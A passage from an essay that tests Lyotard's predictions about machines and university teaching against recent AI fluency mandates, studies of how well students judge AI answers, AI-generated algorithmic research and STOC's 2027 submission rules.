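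California in 2024 and Illinois in 2025 passed laws to keep qualified people in charge of community college courses. Lyotard didn't consider that teachers might gain legal protection. A union can defend its members' jobs without taking a position on what Lyotard called the life of the spirit.

The political scientist Kevin Munger expects this kind of resistance. In *Saving Academics from Themselves* (Munger, 2026), he considers the cynical view that only protectionism and the prestige of a degree keep AI universities from taking off. He responds that such struggles always determine whether and how people adopt a new technology. He cites a paper by the economists David Cutler and Edward Glaeser, who attribute the nearly thousand-year history of universities to "survival through reinvention". Oxford still teaches today, though it has very little in common with the Oxford of the eleventh century.

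Munger writes mainly about research, and he fears that academics will act like a dockworkers' union, keeping out better tools to protect their way of life. His case that universities will survive is persuasive, but it offers professors less comfort than it seems to, because universities that survive by changing almost everything about themselves could also change who does the teaching.

Li and colleagues' interviews with 25 teachers offer small signs of how the work may change. About a quarter of the teachers noticed a change in how students used human help, and one reported fewer emails about logistics and fewer visits to office hours. The teachers had also taken on new work, designing the AI tools and continually adjusting them. One changed a prompt several times, but the AI still gave away the answers to the discussion questions.

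## What remains to be taught: asking, judging and inventing

Lyotard thought machines would still leave teachers something to teach, "not contents, but how to use the terminals". Students would need to learn new languages, presumably the commands that computers accept. They would also need skill in what he called the language game of interrogation, which meant knowing which memory bank to consult and how to word the question to avoid misunderstandings. He thought universities should require elementary training in computing, and especially in telematics, much as they required fluency in a foreign language.

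### One question at two machines

Suppose a history student in 1979 wanted to know whether English labourers became better off after the Black Death. At a terminal, she first had to choose a data bank. One on history might list articles about labourers, one on economics articles about wages, and one on medicine many articles about plague. She then had to put her question into the commands of that service, perhaps as a request for every record containing "plague", "wages" and "England". She would miss an article filed under "Black Death" and "earnings". If she searched for "plague" alone, she would also get records about fleas and locusts. She ended up with a list of references, perhaps with summaries, and still had to find the articles and read them.

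A student today can type a question into a language model in the words she would use with a friend. The model writes an answer in seconds, and may search several collections first. She doesn't need to know a command language and seldom has to choose a data bank.

She still has to decide what she is asking. "Better off" could mean that labourers were paid more, that their pay bought more bread, or that they could more easily leave a bad master. If prices rose as fast as pay, labourers were better off in the first sense but not the second. The student of 1979 might have discovered the difference while reading the articles, but the student with a language model has to see it beforehand or notice which meaning the answer assumes.

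Now suppose the model answers that labourers could buy twice as much within two years, because so many had died that employers had to compete for the rest. The reason is sensible, but the figure may be wrong, and she can't tell that from the wording. Lyotard's list of skills doesn't mention judging an answer, unless he meant to include it in the "etc." at the end. Leaving it out was reasonable in 1979, because his data banks held established knowledge, and a query returned a record that an author had written and an editor had accepted. A bad query was usually easy to recognize, because it returned nothing or hundreds of irrelevant articles. A language model writes a new answer each time, and that answer can be wrong even if all its training text was right.

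### From the terminal to "AI fluency"

Few writers on AI in education take up this part of the forecast directly. One who does is Dennis (2025), whose article *Postmodern Paradox* defends postmodern thought against repeated announcements of its death. Dennis suggests that teachers who work with "teacherbots", machines or software that assist or replace teachers, may have to focus less on content and more on helping students use machines. In support, Dennis quotes Lyotard's sentence about entrusting teaching to machines, but stops just before Lyotard makes almost the same suggestion in a stronger form that leaves out content entirely. Dennis makes the suggestion in a single sentence and doesn't describe a course that works this way.

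Some universities now require training of roughly the kind Lyotard proposed, though nothing suggests they took the idea from him. Ohio State's *AI Fluency* promises that every student from the class of 2029 onward will graduate fluent in both a field of study and the use of AI in that field. The provost, Ravi Bellamkonda, calls such students "bilingual", which is close to Lyotard's comparison with a foreign language.

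Ohio State's *2025-2026 AI Fluency Roadmap Report* lists six things students should learn. One is how the form and quality of a prompt affect the output, which is Lyotard's skill of wording the question. Another is how to assess outputs critically for accuracy and relevance, a skill he left out. None of the six is about choosing a memory bank.

The university has not followed Lyotard in dropping content. Ohio State (2026) says its colleges will fit AI into existing degrees without adding credits, and vice provost Norman Jones says the focus "remains squarely on the discipline". But if the degree gets no longer, an hour spent on prompts has to replace an hour spent on something else, unless it also teaches some chemistry or history.

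Purdue University has moved even further from teaching students to use the terminal. It requires AI coursework of all undergraduates who entered in the fall of 2026 and prepared 22 courses, worth one to four credits each. Most students have already used AI tools when they arrive. The requirement therefore emphasizes critical thinking, responsible use and deciding whether AI suits a task at all, rather than how to operate the tools, according to Purdue University's *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*. Purdue has kept the content and left out most of the lessons on operating the tools, the reverse of what Lyotard expected.

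Purdue also wants its graduates ready for the workforce, and Lyotard was more accurate on this point. He foresaw "a vast market for competence in operational skills". *The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025), an essay on teaching with AI, cites British figures that put the wage premium for AI skills at 23 percent. The premium may not last once every graduate has those skills.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, accuse universities of hypocritically mandating AI across the curriculum and then punishing students for AI-assisted coursework as dishonest. They cite Ohio State as an example of the mandate. Ohio State's *AI Fluency FAQs* partly answer the charge, stating that no course has to use AI and that instructors decide what to allow and should tell their students. That is consistent enough within one course, but a student who takes five courses may have to follow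 five different rules.

### Whether a beginner can judge the answer

Both universities assume that students can learn to assess what a machine tells them. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* goes further and makes checking the centre of education. It starts from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who thought that constant explanation keeps pupils dependent on the explainer. On this view a chatbot is one more explainer, and students should question its answers and compare them with other sources. But a student may already need to know the subject to do this well.

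*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high-school graduates and hard problems from the entrance examination for India's institutes of technology. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. Some participants saw the answers without explanations. They judged correctly 80 percent of the time when they said they knew how to solve the problem, but only 46.7 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, when they said they could not solve it. This group had only about 25 people, so the exact figures could easily shift, but the gap is large.

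Explanations were of limited help. When participants saw the AI's argument for its answer, they accepted more of the right answers (74 percent, up from 60) but also slightly more of the wrong ones (58 percent, up from 54). They did better when they saw arguments for and against the answer, accepting 68 percent of the right ones and 47 percent of the wrong ones. A teacher could teach this as a habit, since any student can ask a model for the case against what it has just written. Still, on problems that participants could not solve, no kind of explanation raised their accuracy above 59 percent.

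Students might instead learn from experience when to trust a machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to always argue for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate assistant 38 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 percent.

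Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to mislead, so students will meet far fewer false answers than these participants did. But students who study alone with a machine have no other person or source to check its answers against, and the experiment isolates that problem. A professor who marks their work provides this check, as does an answer key for questions that have one.

Knowing the field is not enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the errors researchers had planted. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that only one of ten experts checked an AI system's citations before coming across a mistake. Training in the use of machines could help, because these experts could have checked the citations but mostly didn't think to.

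In the comments on *Teaching Humanities in the AI Era*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader who signed as ESH asked whether people don't need remarkable knowledge of a subject to write decent prompts, push the model in better directions and filter out the rubbish. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that it depends on the use. Writing good exam questions for a logic course takes a deep background, but a traveller can get useful advice without one. Easwaran had also used a model to help write a small program that finds the two points in Massachusetts with the longest drive between them. Another reader immediately guessed Provincetown and Williamstown, the sort of check someone who knows the map can make.

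Lyotard was right that students would need to learn how to question machines, but he was wrong to treat this as an alternative to learning a subject's content. A history student who has read about medieval prices will ask a better question about wages, and she has some chance of noticing a bad answer.

### When everyone has the same data

A student who can ask and judge well still has no advantage over others who can do the same. Lyotard saw this and limited his forecast because of it. He called data banks "the Encyclopedia of tomorrow" and, because they hold more than any of their users could, "nature" for postmodern people. Competence, he says, requires finding the data that bear on a problem "here and now" and organizing them into a strategy, which takes more than a good memory or easy access to a computer.

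Lyotard explains this with the game-theory idea of a game of perfect information, in which every player knows all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. Poker is not such a game because the players hide their cards, so a player can gain an advantage by finding out more. Lyotard thinks students are in this position while they are learning. In chess, which is a game of perfect information, both players see the whole board, so an advantage has to come from doing something new with what they both know. He thinks research could be pictured as a game like chess, since the data are in principle open to any expert and "there is no scientific secret".

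Lyotard uses the term "perfect information" loosely. Two historians with access to the same archive seldom know the same things, because neither has read all of it. His closing demand that the public get free access to the data banks also implies that not everyone had that access.

A more serious difficulty is that a game of perfect information need not reward imagination at all. In tic-tac-toe, a child who has memorized the right reply to every move cannot lose. Chess also has a best way to play in theory, but nobody can work it out in full, so human players rely partly on ideas. Lyotard could have drawn this objection from his own note 196, which quotes the mathematician Émile Borel on games that have no best way to play, namely those without perfect information. If research were like chess, a machine that calculated far enough would not need imagination. Computers have beaten the best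 human chess players since the late 1990s.

Unlike chess players, researchers can also change the rules of their game, and Lyotard counts this as imagination too. But his main definition of imagination is more modest: the ability to connect series of data that people had treated as separate. A city's water engineers may know which streets have lead pipes, and its schools may know which children have trouble reading. Someone who compares the two lists makes a new move without collecting any new data.

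Lyotard concluded that education should include training in anything that helps people make such connections. In Humboldt's university, a chemist who ventured into history only caused confusion, because it was the philosophers' job to connect the sciences. Without a philosophy to connect them, Lyotard expected people from different fields to work in teams and brainstorm. He ends the chapter by saying that a professor is no better than such teams at imagining new moves.

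His support for this is weaker than the sentence suggests. Two paragraphs earlier he admits that teams do best at carrying out a task within a given model, and that their advantage is less certain for imagining a new one. He names four places where teams had apparently managed it, among them the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. But those teams included professors, and he adds that it is hard to separate what the team contributed from the talent of its members.

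### Ideas from a machine

Lyotard did not consider that the new idea might come from the machine. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A telephone company faces this problem when joining 500 villages with as little cable as possible. Researchers had looked for decades for a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

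*Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) describes a similar division of labour on the related problem of choosing the links of such a tree so that traffic doesn't pile up on any one of them. Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, discovered the first version of the algorithm and a result about how hard the problem is. The human researchers simplified both, connected the second to earlier work, and wrote the paper. Lyotard thought teams were better at carrying out a task than at conceiving something new, but in both cases people carried out the main idea after the machine had conceived it.

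The work was divided differently in *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), which is about splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest possible total weight. The author had proved a bound for one special kind of network, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced one for networks in general. But the approach behind another result began in a conversation, when a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, mentioned that an algorithm from his earlier work would also run under the rules of this problem. The author wondered whether it could replace the approach that others had taken, and asked the model to try. The model quickly wrote up a key proof and identified the remaining obstacle. Two people made the connection by talking, which is imagination almost exactly as Lyotard defined it, though both worked in the same field.

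If anything, these results make it easier to believe that professors have no special gift for invention, and they raise the same doubt about the teams that Lyotard put in their place. In his account, memory banks store and pass on knowledge while people connect it, but a language model can do some of both. Its training text also comes from many disciplines, so it already spans the boundaries that he wanted teams to cross.

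This evidence is narrow, however, because all three problems come from one branch of computer science, where a proof settles whether an idea works. People also chose the problems, and none of the solutions changed what computer scientists consider worth asking. The solutions therefore do not test Lyotard's second kind of imagination, which is changing the rules of the game.

Meanwhile, computer scientists have started to change some of their own rules. In August 2026, Feige observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for the major conferences, were becoming more frequent. STOC, a leading conference in the field, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important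 problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but one author of each submission must explain the work in a video.

The rule doesn't specify who or what must have had the idea, but it requires a person who understands it. In effect, the committee wants a short lecture. Lyotard thought universities could do without lectures to pass on established knowledge, and perhaps they can, but the committee would use this one to judge whether the lecturer understands the idea. The test is imperfect, since an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. An examiner who asked questions afterward would be harder to fool.
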